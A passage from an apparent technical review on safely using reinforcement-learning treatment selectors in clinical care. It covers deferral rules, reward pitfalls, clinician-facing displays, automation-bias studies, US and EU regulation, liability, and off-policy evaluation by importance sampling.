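| Option 1 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Option 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.23 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the five values, which is 0.03 for option 1 and 0.17 for option 2. A selector that used only the means would pick option 2. With a deferral threshold of 0.10, the system instead sends the case to a clinician, because the models' values for option 2 are too spread out.

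The digital-twin system works this way with five networks. If *μ*<sub>a</sub> is the mean value of treatment *a* and *σ*<sub>a</sub> its standard deviation, it consults an expert when

$$\tanh\Big(\max_a \frac{\sigma_a}{|\mu_a|}\Big) > 0.2$$

The tanh function keeps the result below 1 and barely changes small numbers. Qin and colleagues divide by four instead of five when calculating the standard deviation, which raises option 2's relative spread to 0.26 and gives a final score of 0.25. This system would therefore also consult an expert.

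The formula has two weaknesses that a designer can fix. It takes the largest spread among all treatments, so a drug that nobody would give this patient can trigger a referral. It should use only the listed options. Dividing by the mean also makes the result depend on how the designer scores outcomes. If death is scored as −1 instead of 0, the same survival estimates give option 1 a mean of 0.44 and a relative spread of 0.13. Option 1 then also exceeds the threshold of 0.10, although nothing about the patient has changed. Counting the models that favor each option avoids this problem, because option 2 beats option 1 in only three of the five models whichever scale the designer uses.

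With its threshold of 0.2, the system requested expert input in 13.1% of simulated cases and 39.9% of cases in the cancer records. A model trained on earlier data, rather than a clinician, answered these requests, so the experiments measure how often the system would request input but not whether that input would improve its choices. Qin and colleagues also made the simulated patients about 22 years older after 1,000 steps, and the system kept learning. Because a model stood in for the experts, this did not test whether real experts would correct the system's mistakes about older patients.

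A threshold that works on one kind of case may fail on another. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested a rule that accepts an answer only if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.90. For Jev, a model that scores a supplied list of answers, 98.5% of accepted answers were correct on examination questions, but only 84.6% were correct on descriptions of patients to diagnose. A hospital therefore needs to set its threshold using its own recent patients. The threshold should also depend on the stakes. Zhao argues that a system should need more evidence when its actions are more immediate and irreversible. By the same reasoning, a small disagreement should be enough to defer a decision about surgery but not one about repeating a blood test.

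The five models can agree and still be wrong. If doctors treated the sickest patients differently for reasons missing from the records, all five learn the same error. They may also agree about a kind of patient that is absent from their training data. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the check for unusual patients separate from the check on the model's confidence. A simple check for unusual patients would defer whenever the records contain fewer than 20 close matches.

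Their design for long-term conditions such as diabetes sends each decision down one of three routes:

- **No clinician needed:** the system carries out low-risk tasks, such as scheduling a visit, if it is confident and the patient is typical.
- **Review with a default:** for a standard change of medication, the clinician sees a recommendation, which goes ahead if they do not respond in time.
- **Clinician must decide:** nothing happens until the clinician has reviewed a high-risk decision, an unusual patient or a recommendation with low confidence.

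The default is the weak point because, in a busy clinic, a clinician's failure to respond would count as approving a drug. For treatment choices, a default is reasonable only if it leaves care unchanged and waiting is safe. Singh and colleagues tested other parts of their design on simulated patients but did not test the routing.

A filter can also check each action before the system takes it. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight algorithms to manage simulated diabetes within safety limits. The policies frequently broke those limits on new simulated patients. A filter that predicted the effect of each action and blocked the unsafe ones largely solved the problem, and increased the time patients spent in the target glucose range by 13 to 14% for the stronger algorithms. The filter's predictions also came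 from learned models, so both the policy and the filter could fail on a sufficiently unusual patient.

### The reward favours the wrong option

A selector can still choose the wrong option after the unacceptable ones are removed. One safeguard is to train policies on several reasonable rewards and send the patient to a clinician whenever the policies disagree. In the low blood pressure study, this would have sent the sickest patients to a clinician, because the policies trained on two of the three rewards recommended no treatment for them and the third policy did not.

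The failure is easy to miss because average results can improve while a small group does worse. Suppose survival rises by 2 percentage points among 950 ordinary patients and falls by 20 points among 50 high-risk ones. The first group has 19 more survivors and the second has 10 more deaths, so overall survival rises by 0.9 points. Evaluators need to see the high-risk group's results separately.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), Murphy and Saenz produced this failure in simulation. They trained a small medical language model to ask questions about a patient and then choose an action, with a penalty for each question. When they rewarded only the final result, average reward often rose, but the model tended to stop asking too early and failed on rare dangerous cases. For one patient with abdominal pain, the best strategy collected four findings before choosing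 emergency treatment, but the model chose an action after one. Rewarding questions that reduced uncertainty improved the diagnostic results in three training runs. The diagnostic test set contained only two high-risk cases, so the study is better evidence of how this failure arises than of how often it occurs.

Adding intermediate rewards can also make results worse. Singh and colleagues trained a program to treat simulated diabetes patients, and 42% of the patients reached blood sugar control when it was rewarded only for the final result. When it was also rewarded for partial improvement, with otherwise identical training, the figure fell to 17%, below the 27% under simulated clinicians. They suggest that the program earned so much from partial improvement that it had little incentive to reach full control. An intermediate reward is useful only if earning it makes the final outcome more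 likely, and designers need to test that for each one.

Penalties for side effects involve a similar trade-off. In the *Phase I Dose Allocation* simulations, penalising toxic reactions led to fewer patients having them, but the program identified the correct dose less often. Rewarding agreement with doctors avoids the need to choose an outcome. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) takes this approach, on the grounds that actual care often departs from guidelines. However, the reward doesn't distinguish departures that suit the patient from those that are mistakes.

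### Acceptable choices add up to harm

Half a litre of fluid may be reasonable at each of ten decisions, but the resulting five litres may be dangerous. A reviewer who reads the recommendations one at a time will find nothing wrong, because the harm shows only in the running total or when the patient starts to need more oxygen.

Many safe-learning methods limit the *expected* total. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a non-medical paper, points out that a policy can meet such a limit and still take unsafe actions. For example, a policy could meet an average limit of four litres of fluid per patient by giving two litres to half the patients and six to the rest. The paper proposes setting a limit for each step based on how much of the total allowed remains.

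Suppose a hospital allows four litres of fluid in 24 hours, with a decision every four hours, and a patient receives 2.5 litres in the first two decisions. That leaves 1.5 litres for the remaining four decisions, or 375 ml each if the system divides it evenly. The rule would keep a 250 ml option on the list and remove a 500 ml one. In an emergency, a clinician could approve the larger amount now and leave less for later.

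The total must include fluid that the patient received before admission or in another ward. It should also cover the previous 24 hours rather than the calendar day, or a patient could receive the full amount before midnight and again soon after. The running total should be included in the patient's state during training so that the selector can learn that giving fluid now leaves fewer options later.

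Harm can also build up when each treatment is common but the sequence is not. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces OGSRL, a method designed to keep the whole course of treatment close to the recorded data. A classifier called the guardian marks combinations of patient state and treatment that are far from any in the records. Training then limits how much of a patient's course the policy is expected to spend in those combinations. This limit is necessary because small risks at each step add up. For example, a 2% chance of leaving the data at each four-hour decision grows to about 30% over 72 hours. OGSRL also sets limits on low blood oxygen and low urine output.

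Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL only on existing records, which covered 18,923 intensive care stays with sepsis. They estimated a mortality of 1.4% under its policy and 6.3% under the doctors' care. That gain is as implausibly large as the one reported for R-LLMC, the language-model system for sepsis. The comparisons with and without the guardian are more useful. OGSRL's learning method agreed with the doctors 55% of the time with the guardian and almost never without it. For conservative Q-learning, the guardian raised agreement from 79% to 91% but raised estimated mortality slightly, from 4.9% to 5.5%.

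The guardian is used only during training, and its limit applies to an average over patients. A hospital using OGSRL would still need a bedside check for patients who already differ from the training data when they arrive.

Repeatedly doing nothing can be harmful too. Leaving a blood pressure drug unchanged for one more week is usually acceptable, but a selector could make that choice every week for a year. Singh and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a timer that gives the case higher priority for clinician review if the patient has not improved enough after about 8 weeks for high blood pressure or 16 weeks for type 2 diabetes.

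### The proposers share a blind spot or have a stake

Proposers who trained together may all overlook the same treatment, and adding similar colleagues hardly helps. A proposer with a financial stake can also leave out good treatments deliberately. If they list the drug they favour beside two weak alternatives, an accurate selector will pick it every time. An evaluation that considers only the listed options will not reveal a fault in either the selector or the proposer.

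The reward can also reflect a payer's interests. Singh and colleagues based theirs on a US government scheme that pays providers when at least half of their eligible patients reach either full control or a smaller improvement, such as a 15 mmHg fall in blood pressure. They see this as a strength because the payer has already approved the targets. But the scheme also gives providers a reason to concentrate on patients who are close to a target. The method gives more weight in training to records from clinicians who get better outcomes and whose practice fits the payer's goals, so patients depend on those goals matching their own.

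Declarations of interest help, and nobody with a financial interest in an option should propose or approve it. To find shared blind spots, the hospital can ask a clinician from another specialty or hospital to write a second list for a random sample of patients, without seeing the first. The system can also estimate values for unlisted treatments that have enough recorded cases. If the best unlisted treatment has an estimated value of 0.84 and the best listed option 0.78, the experts should explain the omission. They may have a good reason that is not recorded in the data, so the system should not add the treatment automatically.

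These checks depend on a log of every list and choice. Each entry should contain:

- the patient's data as the selector received them, with the time of each measurement
- every option anyone proposed, who proposed it, and which rule or person removed it
- the estimated value of each remaining option, how far the models disagreed, and the probabilities if the system chose at random
- the recommendation, the treatment the patient received, and the clinician's reason for any difference
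- the versions of the list, the rules and the selector

The log would also supply the training data that selectors for bedside proposals now lack.

### The list is out of date

A list of options becomes outdated as new drugs arrive, bacteria become resistant and manufacturers withdraw products. Monitoring after launch should track the signs of this, which include more "none of these" answers, more overrides and a falling success rate for an option that used to work. Each option needs a named owner and an expiry date, and the selector should stop recommending any option that nobody renews by that date.

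Hospitals must be able to remove an option within minutes of a safety warning, but deleting it from the list does not update the selector's values. If the option is a drug, a selector trained while it was available may still favour an earlier treatment, like treatment X in the example above, because that treatment leads to a state where the drug used to help. Until somebody recalculates the values, the system should defer any decision that could lead to the removed option.

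Adding a drug raises the opposite problem, because the selector has no results to estimate its value from. The drug can appear on the list as acceptable but unranked, so clinicians can still choose it. If they give it only to patients for whom everything else has failed, its early results will look poor. With consent and ethical approval, giving it to a small random share of suitable patients would provide a fairer first estimate.

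## Presenting the choice to clinicians and deciding who has the last word

A clinician normally has to approve a recommendation before anyone acts on it, even if it has passed every check. Designers can influence that decision through when the recommendation appears, how many options the screen shows and how much work it takes to disagree. They can also reverse the roles, so that the program draws up the list of options and the clinician picks from it.

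### Committing before seeing the recommendation

Clinicians who propose the options for each patient have already said which treatments they would accept. The system can also prompt them to mark their favourite before it shows its own choice. This gives the hospital a record of what each clinician would have done without the system. It also reduces the risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough.

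The main drawback of asking clinicians to record a choice before they see the system's suggestions is that it takes time, which they may not have in an emergency. They may also defend a choice simply because they recorded it. Researchers have tried both orders with doctors treating simulated sepsis patients, but in separate experiments that differed in other ways, so the results don't show which order leads to better decisions.

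### One recommendation, a shortlist or a warning

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting advice to 228 critical care physicians in the United States. The model behind the advice looked up the 100 most similar moments in past records and compared death rates under 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor plans. It does not learn how a treatment affects later decisions, so it is not reinforcement learning, but a selector's designer must also choose how to present its advice.

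Each physician received one type of advice, chosen at random: the treatment with the lowest death rate, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician chose treatments for four to six difficult cases, one of them without advice. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case.

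| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No type of advice produced significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. The single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than the options to avoid, but not than the options to consider. Sivaraman and colleagues chose cases in which they expected the model to struggle, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the three displays would compare if the advice were good.

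Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it, apparently because they adapted it. When the advice was poor, many chose a similar treatment, for example by keeping the fluid plan and changing the vasopressor. These choices were optimal far more often than treatments that differed more from the recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data, so it needs confirmation. Physicians also showed signs of automation bias. They chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions when they saw it, compared with 8.0% when they did not, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good.

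Some physicians disliked seeing several options. One wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". But similar confidence may reflect a real tie. In the earlier example, a vasopressor had an estimated value of 0.76 and fluids 0.74, with a standard error of nearly 0.06 for the difference. A single recommendation or a ranking would hide how close they are. Showing the values reveals the gap, but a clinician may read 0.76 as this patient's chance of survival. It would be better to tell clinicians that the records show no clear difference between the two.

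Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting the physician open further options. A selector could highlight one option and show the rest of the experts' list when the physician clicks for more.

### What an override should require

The screen should let clinicians change the advice with a button, as well as accept or reject it. Without that button, the screen would discourage them from adapting the advice, and adapting it seems to have helped most in that experiment. If the changed treatment is not on the list, the system should treat it as a new proposal and check it for allergies, interactions and dose.

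Asking clinicians why they overrode a recommendation helps the hospital find gaps in the list and errors in the selector. But if accepting takes one click and overriding takes a paragraph, a tired clinician has an incentive to accept. Both should take about the same effort, so the override form should have a short menu of reasons and an optional comment. A hospital might also require a senior doctor's approval for overrides. That could catch some mistakes, but it would give the software more authority than the doctor at the bedside. Requiring approval makes more sense for treatments that nobody had proposed, whether or not the clinician is overriding the system.

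### When the program makes the list and the clinician picks

In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, Milani Fard and Pineau (2011) give two reasons for this reverse arrangement. Several treatments may be nearly equal in value, or the records may be too sparse to identify the best one. Their methods address only the first case.

They define a *non-deterministic policy* as a rule Π that gives a non-empty set of allowed actions for each state. Tang and colleagues call the same thing a *set-valued policy*. In both versions, the program assumes the worst allowed choice at every later step:

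$$Q^{\Pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \min_{a' \in \Pi(s')} Q^{\Pi}(s',a')$$

This equation takes a minimum where a selector's equation takes a maximum. Milani Fard and Pineau prove that the calculation is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the rewards reversed, as if the user were trying to do as badly as possible.

#### Keeping every option within a margin

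In symbols, the margin rule that Tang and colleagues use is as follows, where ζ is the margin and *V\** is the best achievable value:

$$\Pi(s) = \{\, a : Q^{\Pi}(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\, V^{*}(s) \,\}$$

A simpler rule would compare each action's value assuming every later choice is optimal. With a 5% margin, a user who takes the worst allowed action at each of ten decisions could lose 5% every time, even though each action looks nearly optimal on its own. That would leave 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of the best value, so a survival chance of 84% would fall to 50%. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations, the simpler rule's worst case fell below a tenth of the best value.

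The margin is a percentage of the best value because a fixed margin would allow proportionally larger losses for the sickest patients, whose values are lowest. A loss of 0.04 is about 5% of a value of 0.84 but 20% of a value of 0.20. The percentage rule works only if values are zero or more. If the best value were −50, the cutoff would be −47.5, and even the best action would fall below it.

The definition is circular, because the list depends on the values and the values depend on the list. Tang and colleagues' algorithm therefore learns both together:

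1. It estimates *V\** by ordinary Q-learning.
2. At each recorded step, it uses its current estimates to build a temporary list for the next state.
3. It updates the recorded action's value using the worst action on that list. If no action qualifies, it uses the best of all actions.

They prove that this process settles on a unique answer if no state can recur and no reward is negative. But patients can return to earlier states, and in simulations that allowed this, the lists sometimes never settled, especially when the margin was wide or distant rewards counted heavily. Adding the time since admission to the state would prevent states from recurring.

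Tang and colleagues applied the method to 20,940 patients with sepsis. With a 5% margin, half of the 750 patient states had more than one option. Healthier patients had more options on average, so clinicians would have the least choice for the sickest. The program also sometimes rated the highest doses of both fluids and vasopressors as nearly equal to no treatment. They suggest that these patients may have been so ill that the outcome was similar either way. A clinician shown both extremes would learn little about what to do, but could still reject the one that was clearly unsuitable.

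The reverse arrangement therefore works best when the program's values are accurate and the reward leaves out something that matters to the patient. If the values are wrong, the program may remove the right treatment before the clinician sees it, whereas a selector with the same wrong values can only choose badly among treatments that experts have accepted. The better arrangement depends on whether clinicians are more reliable at ruling out bad treatments or at choosing between good ones.

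### What a wildfire game can show about medicine

Milani Fard and Pineau found that people given hints by a program did better at a web navigation task than people or the program alone. Straitouri and colleagues found the same in their wildfire experiment with 1,600 players, where the program removed options instead of just suggesting some.

Each person played ten games on a map of 100 tiles. At every step, players put out the fire on one tile while the other fires could spread. Their score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end. A program trained by reinforcement learning rated every burning tile from 0 to 1 and blocked those rated too far below the best. Straitouri and colleagues varied the allowed gap from 0, which usually left only the top-rated tile, to 1, which left every burning tile available.

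A margin of around 0.1 worked best, producing the gains mentioned earlier of about 30% over free choice and 2.31% over the program alone. Wider margins allowed more of the players' mistakes, while narrower ones gave players less chance to correct the program's. Straitouri and colleagues chose the best margin from dozens using the same games they used to measure its benefit, so the 2.31% gain is probably somewhat too high.

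The experiment shows that narrowing the options can work even when the program is much better than the people using it. A hospital can't infer from it which margin to use or whether there would be any gain. The program could practise in the game, whereas a medical system has to learn from records of what doctors did. The players were not experts and could not override the restriction. Doctors may have more to add because they can examine the patient, but hiding a good option from them could also do more harm.

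In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, which is a closer medical comparison, giving physicians a shortlist of options to consider produced almost the same share of optimal decisions as giving them no advice. But the physicians could ignore the shortlist, and the model behind it was weak on those cases. A fair clinical test would need a better model and a group of doctors who must choose from its list.

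### How doctors respond to reinforcement learning advice

#### Radiotherapy doses

ARCliDS is a reinforcement learning system that recommends a radiation dose for the rest of a patient's treatment, based on the response so far. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which clinicians chose doses for past patients with lung or liver cancer. They entered a dose, saw ARCliDS's recommendation with its predicted benefits and harms, and then entered a final dose. According to the study's 2024 preprint (Niraula and colleagues), 13 clinicians took part, four of whom assessed both cancers.

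The clinicians changed 41 of 72 lung cancer decisions (57%) and 34 of 72 liver cancer decisions (47%), mostly towards ARCliDS's recommendation. They made larger changes when their first dose was further from the recommended one, and their final dose was closer to it when they said they trusted the recommendation more. One clinician changed no lung cancer doses and pointed to trials that found no benefit from higher doses. The same clinician lowered a liver cancer patient's dose from 7 to 4 gray per session, close to the recommended 4.2.

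Agreement between clinicians also rose, from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was still low, and clinicians can agree on a wrong dose. Nobody knows how these patients would have fared on the new doses. ARCliDS itself predicted that the new doses would raise the average chance of controlling the tumour without complications by only about 0.1 percentage points for lung cancer and 0.6 for liver cancer. The study had no group that reconsidered its doses without advice, so some of the changes may have come from taking a second look.

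#### Intensive care prescriptions

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured how doses recommended by the AI Clinician affected the prescriptions of 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for 16 patients described on a screen. For some patients they saw no advice, and for others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with a list of the patient data that had influenced it most.

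The AI Clinician's advice shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one, so explanations made no noticeable difference to how far doctors followed the advice. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow it, so asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor test of its effect. Seeing colleagues' doses shifted prescriptions by an average of 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant.

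The study measured influence but did not test whether doctors could recognise dangerous advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested that with 38 doctors in a mock intensive care room, with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. The researchers wrote the advice to resemble that of a system of this kind, so the results don't show how often the AI Clinician is unsafe. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which called for far too much or too little of a drug. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, reports that doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of these safety labels.

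The doctors prescribed, saw the advice and prescribed again. They then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe ones, they would have either stopped the dose or asked for a senior or second opinion. About 6 of 76 would still have gone ahead unchallenged, although the doses were extreme and the doctors had no other patients to look after. The nurse also tried to persuade each doctor to change their mind about one unsafe recommendation, and two junior doctors gave in and let it proceed.

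At these rates, if 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would stop 8 of those 10 and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so an override is weak evidence that the system was wrong. Unsafe advice made up a third of the recommendations in the experiment, and doctors might become less vigilant if it were much rarer.

Explanations did not help here either. Eye-tracking data from 19 doctors showed that they looked at the system's screen about 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more often at the explanations on it, the patient's chart or the monitor. Designers should not count an explanation as a safeguard unless they have tested whether it helps clinicians catch errors.

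### What US and EU rules require

The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA applies four criteria, two of which concern the data the software uses. Software that analyses medical images or signals does not qualify for the exclusion, which could rule out a selector fed by bedside monitors. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the other two criteria require the software to support a professional's decision and to let the professional review the basis for its advice rather than rely primarily on that advice.

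The FDA used to require software to offer several options to meet the third criterion. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said this forced developers to add artificial choices where guidelines supported only one treatment. Revised guidance replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA does not define that term. A version dated 29 January, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), has replaced the one from 6 January.

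This concession seems little use to a selector that shows only its pick, because if experts have accepted four treatments for a patient, more than one is presumably clinically appropriate. A ranked list is safer. According to CITI Program, a research training organisation, the guidance includes prioritised lists of treatments among its examples of software that typically meets the third criterion. The developer must still satisfy the fourth criterion, which is difficult if the ranking depends on values that a clinician can't trace. National Law Review reports that the new guidance no longer treats time-critical use as a reason to fail the third criterion, but a doctor with two minutes to act may have no time to review the basis for the advice. The guidance is not binding, so a developer of a borderline system should ask the FDA.

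The EU has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, a medium-risk class that requires an outside assessment. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in class III, the highest-risk class. A selector for sepsis would probably be class III, even if a doctor approves every dose.

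The EU's AI Act adds explicit rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, as originally adopted, applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028, so developers need to check the current text.

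### Who is answerable for the result

Suppose a panel writes a list of antibiotics, the selector picks one containing penicillin, a doctor signs the order, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction. Fault depends on more than the doctor's signature. If the patient had told the doctor about the allergy, the doctor should have stopped the order. If the allergy was in the record but the software failed to check it, the software's manufacturer may be responsible, or the hospital may be if it connected the record incorrectly. The panel is not obviously at fault for listing a drug that suits most patients, but it would be if it had left a withdrawn drug on the list.

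Courts would divide the blame differently depending on the country and the facts. In general, doctors must meet the standard of a reasonable colleague, whether they follow software or override it. Hospitals can be liable for their staff and for how they introduce and maintain a system. Manufacturers can be liable for defective products. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

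Responsibility should also match what each person could have known and changed. A doctor can notice that a patient looks too breathless for more fluid, but can't tell from a value of 0.76 that the selector learned from misleading records. The hospital should decide in advance who is responsible for the list, the selector, the safety checks and the final order. It should also give the treating doctor enough time and information to refuse, because requiring a doctor's signature does little to protect the patient if the doctor had no real chance to disagree.

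## Estimating from records whether the selector beats clinicians

Before a selector advises on real patients, a hospital needs evidence that following it would improve on what clinicians do now. Old records can supply some of that evidence, but evaluators have to choose a fair baseline and estimate the results of choices the clinicians didn't make.

### What the selector has to beat

A selector's gain over usual care can come from the experts' list of options as well as from the selection, and comparing the selector with a random pick from the same list separates the two. Suppose 74% of patients survive under usual care and an evaluation finds that 77% would survive under the selector. If 77% would also survive under a random pick, selection added nothing, and the whole gain came from the list, perhaps because the experts left out an outdated drug. If only 71% would survive under a random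 pick, selection added six points, and choosing from the list at random would have been worse than usual care.

| Comparator | Does it choose from the same list? | What the selector shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded care | Not necessarily | The list and the selector together improve on what patients received |
| A model of clinicians' behaviour | Only if the designer restricts it | The same, provided the model copies clinicians accurately |
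| The option most experts favour | Yes, if they vote on listed options | Outcome data add something to a vote |
| The best single expert | Yes, if that expert picks from the list | The hospital gains more than it would by following its best doctor |
| A fixed guideline rule | Only if the rule's options are on the list | Learning adds something to a rule that clinicians can apply by hand |
| A random pick from the same list | Yes | The selector can tell better options from worse ones |

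Only comparators that use the same list isolate the worth of the selection, whereas usual care is what the system would replace.

Few hospitals record how experts would have voted, so researchers substitute the treatment most often given to similar patients, as Matsson and colleagues did for arthritis and sepsis. This is a demanding baseline because it is easy to compute, easy to explain and well supported by the data.

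The best single expert is harder to identify. Records rarely show what other doctors would have done for a patient, and the doctor with the best results owes them partly to luck. If 20 equally good doctors each treat 100 patients who have a 75% chance of survival, the highest recorded survival rate will be about 83% on average. Evaluators should therefore identify the best doctor using one group of patients and compare the selector with that doctor using another.

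The sepsis study by Pei and colleagues includes something close to a random pick from the list, a single proposal drawn at random from the language model. Its estimated value was 0.583, much closer to the clinicians' 0.567 than to the 0.685 estimated when the critic chose among eight proposals. At the Beijing hospital, the estimated gain was small, and picking a proposal at random produced more than half of it.

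### Reweighting patients who received the selector's choice

*Importance sampling* uses the patients whose doctors did what the selector would have done. If doctors make that choice for a quarter of similar patients, each patient who received it counts as four. The weight is therefore 1 divided by the probability that doctors make that choice. Patients who received something else have a weight of zero.

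In this example, an outcome of 1 means survival:

| Patient | Received the selector's choice? | Clinicians' probability of that choice | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 4 | No | – | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | No | – | 0 | 0 |

Three of the five patients survived, so the clinicians' average is 0.60. If *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of patient *i*, *G*<sub>i</sub> the total reward and *n* the number of patients, plain importance sampling estimates the selector's value as

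$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i G_i = \frac{2 + 0 + 1.25}{5} = 0.65$$

The weighted form divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{3.25}{7.25} = 0.45$$

The selector beats the clinicians by five points on one formula and loses by fifteen on the other. The effective sample size explains why neither verdict deserves much trust:

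$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{7.25^2}{4 + 16 + 1.5625} = 2.4$$

A survival rate of 0.45 among 2.4 patients has a standard error of about 0.32, so we cannot tell from these records whether the selector beats the clinicians.

The two formulas disagree because the weights add up to 7.25 rather than 5, the number of patients. Over many samples the weights would average 1 per patient, but in a small sample the average can be far from 1. If patient 2 had survived, the plain formula would have given a survival rate of 145%. The weighted formula's estimate always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes, and it usually varies less from sample to sample.

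The weighted form is biased. With a single patient, the weight cancels out and the formula returns that patient's outcome, even if the selector would rarely have made the same choice. In small samples, the estimate therefore tends to be biased towards the outcomes of recorded care. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) incorrectly calls the weighted form unbiased, although the bias shrinks as the number of patients grows.

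Both forms require two assumptions, set out in Matsson's thesis. *Sequential ignorability* means that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. *Overlap* means that clinicians sometimes make any choice the selector would make in a given state. The probabilities of the clinicians' choices must also be right, and researchers nearly always have to estimate them. If clinicians actually made the choice recorded for the first patient 40% of the time instead of 50%, the weight would be 2.5 and the plain estimate would rise from 0.65 to 0.75.

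Evaluators can use the same records to estimate the value of a random pick from the list. Suppose each patient had two listed options, and clinicians gave patients 4 and 5 their treatments with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. A random pick chooses each option half the time, so every patient now counts, with a weight of 0.5 divided by the clinicians' probability of giving the treatment that patient received. The plain estimate is 0.49 for the random pick and 0.65 for the selector, but the weighted estimate is 0.45 for both.

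### Why long courses of treatment use up the data

When a patient goes through several decisions, the weights for each decision multiply:

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose each patient's treatment involves ten decisions. If clinicians make the selector's choice 80% of the time at each decision, only about 11% of patients receive its choice at all ten. If clinicians make its choice half the time, the share falls to about one patient in a thousand.

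In Matsson's arthritis data, a policy learned by ordinary Q-learning had an effective sample size of 3 out of 779 patients. Giving every treatment at least a 1% chance under the policy raised the effective sample size only to 5. When rewards arrive along the way, evaluators can weight each reward using only the decisions made up to that point, but this doesn't help if the only reward is survival at the end.

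In Pei and colleagues' evaluation, one of the 500 patients accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. In a side experiment, they trained a second network with the same architecture as their clinician model, but a different random starting point and a somewhat stronger preference for the most likely actions. Both models imitated the same doctors, but an estimate based partly on weights gave 0.67 for the clinician model and −0.48 for the second, on a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival. The second model had an effective sample size of 2.5. The clinician model had the full 500 only because the evaluation used it to calculate the weights.

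A high effective sample size for a clinician model therefore doesn't show that the model is accurate. Evaluators should check its predictions against doctors' choices for patients who were not in its training data, and compare its estimated value with the average recorded outcome.

They should also set a minimum effective sample size before they look at any results. For the Beijing hospital, Pei and colleagues required it to be at least 10% of the number of patients used for checking, and never below ten, with no patient carrying more than a tenth of the weight at any step. These limits rule out the worst estimates but don't ensure that a modest benefit can be detected. At a survival rate of about 75%, the effective sample size has to be roughly 830 for a gain of three percentage points to equal two standard errors.

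### Predicting outcomes instead of reweighting them

*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids the weights by learning to predict what would happen under a policy. It goes through the recorded steps as Q-learning does, but with a different target:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')$$

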